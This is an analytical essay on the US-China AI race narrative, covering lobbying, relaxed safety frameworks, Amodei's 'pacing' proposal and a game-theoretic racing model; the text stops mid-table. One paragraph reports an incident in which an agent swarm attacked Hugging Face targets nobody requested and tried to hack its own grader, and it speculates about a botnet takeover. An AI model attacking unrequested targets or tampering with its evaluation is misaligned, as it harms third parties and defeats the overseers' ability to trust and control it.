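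The argument returned in the summer of 2026, after China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, another strong open-weight model. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) reported that American AI companies wanted Washington to regulate Chinese distillation of their models. The Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* reported that the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models, and that Silicon Valley overwhelmingly opposed them.

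In August, Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter arguing that American leadership would depend on a strong open ecosystem rather than on one frontier model. Nvidia posted the same letter on its own site as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Both companies can profit from open models whoever builds them, Microsoft by renting out computers to run them and Nvidia by selling the chips.

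### What senators heard

The companies were already talking this way before DeepSeek. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of testimony, mostly about three lines long, into themes and noted what the speakers took for granted about AI.

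She found three assumptions that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up. One was that AI would bring enormous benefits, a claim senators tended to repeat without the caveats. Another was that its development was inevitable. An Nvidia executive told the subcommittee that the "genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Richard Blumenthal, its chairman, said he didn't think a pause was going to happen.

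Leach calls the third assumption AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. The head of one AI company warned senators against "the Chinese model approach" to regulation and contrasted it with a market-led American approach. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and wanted to promote AI that strengthens open societies. Leach argues that this framing shuts out criticism by making other ways of governing AI look un-American.

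Her study shows that these ideas were circulating before 2025 and that some senators repeated what industry witnesses told them, but it can't show how much this changed anyone's vote. She illustrates each theme with representative quotations, so the reader has to trust her judgement of what was typical. She also overstates the industry's presence when she describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. She counts ten industry representatives but gives the total number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, so the industry's share was either just under half or a little under two-thirds.

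Leach also sees a contradiction in witnesses who call AI inevitable yet fragile enough to need very permissive rules. They can hold both beliefs if they think somebody will certainly build the technology but Americans may not be first. This is the China argument, and it explains why the second and third assumptions so often appear together.

Industry witnesses did not always oppose regulation. At the first of these hearings, in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models. He had changed his position by May 2025, when he told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race that requiring government approval before companies release models would be "disastrous", and that complying with fifty different sets of state rules would be very hard. A licensing agency was not popular with the new administration, so Altman may have been responding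 to political opinion as much as to Chinese progress.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have also cited competition as a reason to relax rules they wrote for themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards it requires. It added that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

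In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

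OpenAI's clause covers any frontier developer and Anthropic's covers competitors in general, so neither is limited to Chinese rivals. In practice the competitor is more likely to be American, because the closest rivals of OpenAI and Anthropic are each other, Google and a few other American firms. If Anthropic were a year ahead of every Chinese developer but had no significant lead over OpenAI, its new policy would not oblige it to pause.

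Each clause has a reasonable argument behind it. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, OpenAI prevents little harm by holding back a similar one. If the most careful developer stops alone, the less careful ones will shape the most advanced models.

But a second dangerous model still adds some risk, since it gives criminals another system to try. And if every developer has a clause allowing it to relax its standards when a rival does, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would slow this process but not stop it, because the rival can always lower its standards again. This outcome is not inevitable, and both companies suspended some of their work over safety concerns in 2026.

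Whether the feared competitor is American matters for policy, because Congress can bind all American companies to safety rules at once, but the United States cannot bind a Chinese company without Beijing's help. A company that fears its domestic rivals will cut corners therefore has good reason to want a federal law that sets the same requirements for everyone. In March 2025 Anthropic was open to mandatory testing, while OpenAI wanted a voluntary system. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down fits Anthropic's new policy better than it may seem, because he was asking for a joint slowdown, and Anthropic no longer promised to slow down alone.

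### Data centres and public opinion

By the summer of 2026 AI companies faced new opposition from many Americans who did not want data centres near their homes, and some industry figures blamed China. In June OpenAI said it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that were writing social media posts blaming data centres for rising electricity prices. Elon Musk's social network X later published similar findings, and Republican politicians also began to blame China.

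The evidence for an influential Chinese campaign was thin. A Wall Street Journal column republished by the Hindustan Times reported that a member of OpenAI's own team said some of the posts it found had "like three views" and that OpenAI was not attributing the whole debate to foreign actors. OpenAI later said that people had real concerns. A poll in Michigan found that 62% of voters opposed data centre development, a level of opposition that a few obscure posts can hardly explain.

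Kevin O'Leary, a businessman and television personality who plans a nine-gigawatt data centre in Utah despite strong local opposition, made a simpler version of the argument on CNN, saying that anyone who wants China to take over should "just stop building data centers". Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quoted him as an example of executives using China to justify an unpopular industry. The essay makes a good case that the argument is convenient for them, which is a reason to check it carefully but doesn't make it false.

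### Strategic worry or commercial interest

Executives may sincerely fear that China will overtake the United States, or they may mention China because it helps them get what they already wanted. Many probably do both, and nobody outside the companies can measure how much each motive matters. But a sincere worry should sometimes lead a company to support policies that cost it money.

Anthropic's support for chip controls is only partial evidence that its China argument is sincere. The controls cost it no sales, because it does not sell chips, and they hold back its Chinese competitors. But they hurt some of its business partners, including Google and Amazon, which have invested in Anthropic and sell cloud computing. Weeks after Google complained that the diffusion rule burdened cloud companies, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) still argued for maintaining and strengthening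 the controls. Anthropic's willingness to accept mandatory testing is somewhat better evidence of sincerity, because it would have to pay for the tests, although its rivals would too.

The other companies give less evidence of this kind, since in these cases the policy that each said would help America would also help its business. OpenAI supported strict controls on China, where it did not offer its products, and looser ones on countries where it hoped to grow. Google wanted fewer restrictions on its cloud business. Meta defended open models, on which it had built its AI strategy. Nvidia, which has the most to lose from chip controls, argues that selling to China helps the United States win. None of this proves that the companies are insincere, since people often come to believe what suits them.

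The companies' requests also differ in how much they depend on the China argument. Without a Chinese rival, there would be little reason to keep American chips out of China or to police Chinese distillation. But the companies would still want free training data, one set of national rules and faster permits for power plants. For those requests, Congress should expect them to show what each policy would do for the American lead and why a cheaper one would not do as well.

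## Denying China chips and using the lead for safety

Some of the people who most want to keep American chips out of China also want American AI companies to slow down. They agree with the Trump administration that China must not overtake the United States. But while the administration wants to keep the whole American lead, they want to widen it by restricting what Chinese developers can buy and copy, and then give up part of it so that companies have more time to make their models safe.

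A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time for safety work, which defeats the purpose if the lead is meant to provide that time. Denying China chips avoids this problem, so people who want to use the lead for safety make export controls central to their strategy. The strategy depends on the controls working, which many people dispute.

### Amodei's argument

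Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the best-known advocate of this position. He set it out in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September 2026 essay in which he called on the industry to slow down for the sake of safety. He calls such a slowdown pacing, and he did not want companies to stop training models. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its own successors. Left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.
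2. AI systems already misbehave in ways that would be catastrophic if the systems were more capable.
3. Extra time would now make AI much safer, because researchers can learn a great deal from studying today's models.
4. If democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese developers who have not slowed down will overtake them, which would be a grave danger.

Conclusion: democracies should slow down, but by no more than their lead over China, and they should make that lead as large as possible.

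Amodei based the claim about misbehaviour on a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He presented this as a worry and gave no calculation. The attack itself is much firmer evidence, and he admitted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

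He now sees more value in extra time because the circumstances have changed. He still thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or do much deceiving, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Today's models can do both. He believes even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well.

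Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed too much, "unpaced" projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he therefore backed restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

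He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from governments where competition law or other rules stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for its competitors.

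### Support for the essay, and suspicion of its author

Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay quickly but briefly. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither had endorsed the full plan. Google DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, also expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had gone nearly as far before the essay appeared. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted him saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

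These executives agreed that the industry should slow down, but it is less clear how many accept Amodei's rule that the lead over China should limit the slowdown, or share his wish to widen that lead with export controls. Some people outside the companies hold all of these views. Several people in Washington recently told Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the research organisation GovAI, that stricter export controls and action against distillation would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with pacing.

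Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives, distrusted Amodei as an advocate of a coordinated slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that bound every company equally would help to keep the leader in front. Amodei presented it as a benefit of coordination that companies would not have to sacrifice "commercial advantage". This conflict of interest is a good reason for Congress, rather than the companies, to decide the pace, but it doesn't show whether the pace is too fast.

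Amodei has since moved closer to Karpf on this. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi, reported that Amodei also backed three bills aimed at restraining China, the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, and wanted states to remain free to go further than federal law on safety. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Zvi supports the three bills and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, but he complained that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, which, if true, means the easiest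 part of the plan to carry out is already falling short.

### A model of racing and caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had a similar but more exact idea before Amodei proposed his rule that a leader can slow down only by as much as it leads. Their paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race between teams that are each trying to build the first very powerful AI. They wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, years before there were export controls on AI chips, and did not mention China.

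Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI. It also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI itself and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

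Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the runner-up trails the leader by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then work safely with probability of about s − D, so winning is worth about s − D to it. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader's AI works safely with probability s. The runner-up values a safe AI built by the leader at 1 − e, so losing is worth s(1 − e) to it. The runner-up therefore gains by cutting its safety whenever s − D is greater than s(1 − e), that is, whenever s is greater than D/e.

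If the leader's safety level is above D/e, the runner-up cuts its precautions to get in front. The leader then has to cut its own, and this continues until its safety level falls to D/e, which is the level Armstrong and colleagues give for the leader, with a maximum of 1.

If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 1, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.5 would tempt the runner-up to drop to almost 0.3, because the runner-up values defeat at zero and would have nearly a 30% chance of a safe victory. The leader can be sure of staying ahead only if it lowers its safety level to 0.2. If the enmity is 0.5 and the leader is at 0.4, the runner-up would have to drop to 0.2 to win. Its expected payoff would be 0.2 whether it won that way or lost (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to cut safety.

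| Lead (D) | Runner-up's enmity (e) | Most safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Nobody knows how to measure D or e in the real race, so the percentages are not forecasts. The useful result is that the amount of safety the leader can manage depends on both its lead and its fear of the rival, and that halving the fear does as much good as doubling the lead. Amodei's rule covers only the lead.

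Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but only the runner-up's enmity enters the calculation above. If the United States is the leader, the caution it can exercise depends on how badly China would take an American victory. Export controls might therefore widen the American lead and still reduce safety. If they widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised China's enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the safety level the United States could maintain would fall from 0.4 to about 0.33.

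There is some sign this could happen. Alberto quoted the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". In a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci objected to Amodei's calling China a "grave danger" and "militarily existential" while hoping to negotiate with it. He cited a study which found that negative descriptions of adversaries make the public less willing to cooperate with them, though he conceded that it did not cover political leaders. A hostile editorial and one study of public opinion don't show how much the controls have changed what Chinese leaders are willing to risk.

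The enmity might also be lower than Americans assume. The November 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence and are content to follow a year or two behind while they put AI into factories, drones and robots. Such a rival would have little reason to abandon its precautions to come first, so the leader could be quite careful even with a small lead.

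The number of teams matters because D is the gap between the best team and the next best, and the leading American company's closest rivals are other American companies. The United States can use its lead over China for safety only if its own companies stop racing each other, which is why Amodei wants them to coordinate. In the paper's formula, if enmity is 1 and capabilities vary over as wide a range as safety levels do, the average chance of disaster rises from two-thirds with two teams to five-sixths with five.

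Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. On the same assumptions, the chance of disaster is one-half if two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and two-thirds if they know both. The leader cuts its precautions when everyone can see that the race is close. Public rankings of American and Chinese models might therefore do some harm as well as good, although it is hard to see how anyone could regulate or negotiate without them.

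### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that they left out differences in how much teams hate each other, uncertainty about how good rivals are, and changes in the race over time. They also assumed that one team wins everything at a single moment. If several countries end up with similar AI systems, a careless runner-up can still cause a disaster after a careful leader has won, so the leader's precautions protect people much less.

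The model also has no government that can punish a team for neglecting safety. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader proposed adding a regulator. Another point was that developers may need some safety to make AI that works in the real world. A company will find it hard to sell agents that attack the wrong targets. If some precautions improve the product, they don't slow the leader down, and the conflict between safety and speed is weaker than in the model.

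The most important omission for American policy is that the runner-up's capability depends partly on the leader's. Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation, published research and other routes, so a slower United States would give them less to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) estimated that China was six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies so closely. If these rough estimates are even approximately right, a month of American delay would shorten the lead by less than a month. Amodei's fourth premise, which concerns Chinese developers who have not slowed down, would then be too pessimistic, because some of them would slow down whether they wanted to or not.

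### How large a lead is enough

Amodei wants a lead "as large as possible", almost exactly what Jake Sullivan wanted when he changed American policy on chips in 2022. Neither man said how large the lead should be. Qian made this the main objection to the position in an essay published in December 2026. When people in Washington said they would be more comfortable with pacing if the United States were further ahead, Qian asked how far ahead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian concluded that in practice the answer was always a larger lead.

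The condition for slowing down might then never be met. Over the past year, tests have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet Americans keep saying that China is catching up. When test results are reassuring, people point to something else that might let China win, such as its engineers, its electricity or the popularity of its open-weight models. Qian argues that most of these have little effect on how fast the best models improve, and that the fear behind them is mainly psychological. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development unless Americans deal with that fear.

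Two American officials differ on how large the lead is, but neither concluded that the United States could safely give any of it up. In clips played on a June 2026 Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was "trailing substantially" and that the United States wanted to keep its lead. David Sacks has put the lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

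Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) asked a version of Qian's question before Qian did: a lead in which abilities, by how much, and for how long? Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei never showed how a small advantage in frontier models would lead to military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. Without that explanation, nobody can work out how large a lead would prevent such domination.

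Amodei has a partly convincing answer to Qian. His rule sets a maximum for the slowdown without requiring a minimum lead, so a country that is six months ahead can slow down by less than six months today. The race model supports this, since any lead above zero allows some safety, and a lead equal to the runner-up's enmity allows complete safety. Zvi reported that in Part 2 Amodei said the United States was already far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Qian's objection is stronger against people who want to widen the lead first and slow down later, because they can always find a reason to wait longer.

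But Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, and by his own figures the lead is only about half a year. Under his rule, the United States couldn't take that much time alone, because China would pull ahead. It would need a much longer lead, an agreement with Beijing, or Chinese developers who slow down when American ones do. A longer lead may be possible. Astral Codex Ten estimated that having ten times as much compute as China was worth a lead of one to two years, and a year later 80,000 Hours put the American advantage at about 16 times. The actual lead is shorter, probably in large part because Chinese developers follow so closely. A policy that stopped them from doing so might produce roughly the lead he needs, but the existing controls haven't.

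Recursive self-improvement could make a small lead grow, which better explains why nobody names a number of months. If American companies achieve it six months before Chinese ones and their research then goes four times as fast, they will have made two years' progress at the old speed by the time China reaches it. If the Americans slow down too much, China gets this advantage instead, and the Americans may never catch up. For anyone who expects this, a few months could be decisive, and a cautious country would want as large a lead as possible.

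This is the best argument for Sacks's view that every month counts, but such fast progress would also leave less time for safety checks. Bauschard asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other kind of strength irrelevant. Amodei proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to deal with this. However, if American companies hold back just before the decisive stage, the limit can last only until Chinese developers approach that stage.

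The United States could still decide in advance how much of its lead it was willing to use. If officials estimated the lead at six months, give or take two, they could allow a delay of up to four months for testing and safety work, and shorten it if Chinese models improved faster than expected. This rule would address much of Qian's objection, because officials would have to say what they were waiting for, but it would depend on good measurements. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued in September 2026 that nobody can measure the frontier, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. If he is right, officials would have to keep more of the lead in reserve and allow a shorter delay.

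## The view that the race is misdescribed

The Trump administration and Amodei disagree about how to run the race with China, but both assume that China is racing towards much the same goal. Some researchers think this is a mistake. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, calls the race between the two countries for global dominance through AI a fiction, and he worries that believing in it could make it real. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, makes a weaker claim. He told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026 that the two countries do compete, but that building the most powerful model is not Beijing's main goal.

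Both claims are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of the work people do, and superintelligence, which means AI that outperforms the best human minds at everything. People use both terms loosely, so it is harder to tell who is trying to build what.

### The fiction argument

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the strong version of the race story, in which recursive self-improvement gives the leading country an economic and military superiority that it never loses. He finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader hold its position indefinitely, but he denies that two governments are already racing to get there. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his paper at length.

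He first argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. Many Americans say they are trying to win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh sees no matching effort in China, where people discuss AI competition in quite different terms.

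Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and the best-known American advocate of racing, seems to have agreed at first. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* did much to spread the strong version, but in it he warned of what could happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI", which implies that the Chinese Communist Party had not yet done so.

Ó hÉigeartaigh says that the strong version of the race story comes almost entirely from the West, and that many of the people promoting it gain from it through investment, looser rules or influence. American AI companies have found it useful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article by one of his co-authors, repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in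 government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares this with earlier arms races, in which groups with privileged information and an interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison helps explain how a false story could spread, but it doesn't show that this one is false. Some of the people who tell the story believe it, as Ó hÉigeartaigh's allies acknowledge. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that there is a real race to AGI, but that it is between companies, most of them American.

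If Americans treat AI as a weapon that no rival may have, they will cut corners on safety to get it first, and China may decide that it has to do the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that neither country is yet behaving as the nuclear powers did. Governments have not imposed the same level of secrecy, and Washington has let Nvidia sell China H200 chips under certain conditions, which would be odd in a race for supremacy. But if Beijing became convinced that Washington was racing, it might feel compelled to join, and the United States could then lose a race it had started.

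There is a little direct evidence of this effect. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in summer 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

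Better evidence comes from what Beijing did about chips. Chan told the committee that the first Trump administration's controls, and then Biden's in 2022 and 2023, "sent shockwaves through China's Party-state system" and led officials to put self-sufficiency in chips first. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Chinese regulators simplified their approval process after the 2023 controls. In both cases, though, Beijing was reacting to what Washington did rather than to how Americans talked about AI, and neither reaction was a bid for superintelligence. Beijing sped up existing plans, having set out in 2014 to lead the world in every major part of the chip industry by 2030.

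Ó hÉigeartaigh also sees a danger in decision makers disagreeing about whether superintelligence is close or a fantasy, even if nobody is lying or exaggerating. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed vastly about how destructive the bombs were. A Chinese official who regards AI as a useful industrial tool could badly misread an American who regards it as a decisive weapon, and either could provoke the other without meaning to.

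### Competing for different prizes

At a committee hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", Chan called export controls a critical tool and said that the United States must keep its best models ahead. But he said that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". They want a general-purpose technology that will improve factories, hospitals, schools, research and government services, and their military and security agencies want it for defence and attack.

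In his account, China is therefore running several races, which he names as efficiency, adoption, and the integration of AI into the physical world.

The race for efficiency means getting more out of fewer chips. Chinese developers rely heavily on models that activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, which saves computing power. DeepSeek and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) use a method that reduces the computation needed to relate each part of a long text to the others. Moonshot built one of its Kimi models to run on less precise numbers, so that it needs less memory. American companies use all these methods too, but the methods are less central to their research because they have more chips.

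If Chan is right, the United States could win the race it talks about most while losing others that get little attention. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* makes a similar argument. It counts five races, including the integration of AI into the economy and into national security organisations, and judges that the United States might have a narrow lead in the sprint for AGI but a "far more precarious" position in the rest. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* goes further and argues that neither country can achieve true technological dominance.

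These authors' arguments don't depend on Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race is a fiction, and some of the authors would probably reject it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. Ó hÉigeartaigh agrees with him about the race between companies.

The weaker claim also has a limit that its supporters tend to overlook. Beijing wants its open-weight models used everywhere and its robots in every factory, which is much the same goal as that of David Sacks, who wants the world to run on American technology. So even if Beijing and the Trump administration are not both racing to AGI, they may still be competing for adoption.

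### What Beijing's plans say

Outsiders can't directly observe the Chinese leadership's discussions, so, as Abiri points out, scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public messages and successive revisions of its rules. The evidence is therefore more circumstantial than it is for Washington, but the public documents fit Chan's description well.

The main policy is the "AI Plus" initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, describes a plan to speed up AI adoption across virtually every industry and part of society between 2025 and 2035. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) lists targets of a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for smart devices and AI agents, and a new stage of "intelligent economy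 and intelligent society" by 2035.

These are targets, and penetration is a loose measure. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could meet the targets without its factories becoming any more productive. But the targets show what the State Council has told provinces and ministries to work on. According to Transformer, the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

A companion policy for manufacturing is more specific. Officials want factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models, and they want specialised models for every industrial sector. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* adds that officials will select 1,000 benchmark enterprises and build "a globally leading open-source" ecosystem. These officials plainly care about China's rank in the world, and they want it to lead in industrial use.

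The current five-year plan, released in March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which Transformer reads as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any particular approach. The Chinese term is also less loaded than the English one, since a more direct translation would be "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The plan gives much more weight to embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines), and it demands "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led export controls, above all those on chips.

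The Chinese state is funding similar priorities. According to Chan, embodied AI is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, though the fund is not only for AI. Amadori and colleagues report a separate Chinese commitment of 1 trillion yuan to AI and robotics, citing an announcement by the Bank of China, a state-owned lender.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the state newspaper People's Daily. Trump makes similar comparisons to explain why one country must win, while Chinese officials use them to explain why every industry should adopt AI.

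The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reports that an unnamed Chinese expert told a meeting in Tokyo that AGI attracts some interest in China but drives neither Party policy nor most investors' decisions. One anonymous expert's remark is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the plans.

Critics of the race framing also stress that Beijing has made no concerted move to gather the country's computing power in one place, which they think any serious state effort to build AGI would need. I think this is the least convincing part of their case.

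The American government has not pooled the country's computing power either, and nobody concludes from this that American companies aren't racing. If private companies can race in the United States, they could also race in China, and what the leaders of Chinese companies want matters as much as what the State Council wants.

### What Chinese AI companies say

Several of those leaders do want AGI. Transformer acknowledges that the chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said so. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba with Meta among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence, and cite a Bloomberg report in which Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective. Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies, so this counts against the claim that only Americans talk this way.

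The critics reply that these companies' spending doesn't match their stated aims. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But that compares a start-up with the best-funded company in the industry. Alibaba is a fairer example. It plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Chan puts Microsoft's spending in 2025 at about $80 billion. Alibaba's annual figure is less than a quarter of that, but it is still a very large investment.

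Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Most American developers expect to get there mainly by training larger models with more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, doubt this insofar as they argue that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. Researchers who share this view see robots as a route to AGI, so they have less reason than Chan to see China's spending on robotics as the pursuit of a different goal.

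It is hard to tell how much of the Chinese approach is a choice rather than a necessity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that relying entirely on computing power would make no sense for companies with fewer advanced chips and less capital, and that China's strengths are its industry, its data and its large pool of mid-level talent. Chan likewise cites both Beijing's priorities and the shortage of chips and money.

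The controls may be part of the reason China isn't racing, which is a problem for critics who want Washington to ease them because China isn't racing. Wu's statements suggest that if Alibaba could buy as many advanced chips as Microsoft, it would use a good share of them to pursue AGI. Today's evidence isn't enough to determine whether China doesn't want to race or lacks the means to.

### Signs that Beijing sees a contest

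Chinese officials clearly think that falling behind in AI would be dangerous. The State Council was already treating AI as an international contest in 2017, before most of the American lobbying that critics complain about, and regulators later loosened their rules for fear of losing. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the authorities had warned Chinese AI leaders against travelling to the United States, for fear that Americans would press them for confidential information or detain them as bargaining chips. The government would be unlikely to worry about this if it saw AI only as a way to run factories better.

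Chan himself calls China's effort to build a chip industry that foreign governments can't cut off "Manhattan Project-like". An AGI programme would need chips more than any other input, so success would let Beijing pursue AGI quickly if it changed its mind. But a country that wanted AI only for its factories, hospitals and army would also want its own chips after losing access to foreign ones.

Ó hÉigeartaigh partly anticipates this. He writes that people who find superintelligence fanciful may still support some of the same actions as those who expect it soon, because they want to stay ahead in an important technology during a tense rivalry. This probably describes Beijing best. The point weakens his argument in practice, because an American official who has to respond to subsidies, secrecy and military use may not care much which belief led to them.

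The strong race story therefore fails as an account of Chinese policy, at least on the public evidence. Calling the race a "fiction" goes too far, though, if that suggests there is no rivalry or that Chinese companies have no interest in AGI. The two countries are competing over AI, but American officials have mostly misjudged what the Chinese government is competing for.

### Ahead in use, behind in models

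If Chan is right, China could come out ahead without ever building the best model. His testimony gives a mixed picture of how far it has got:

| Area | China in April 2026 | United States in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
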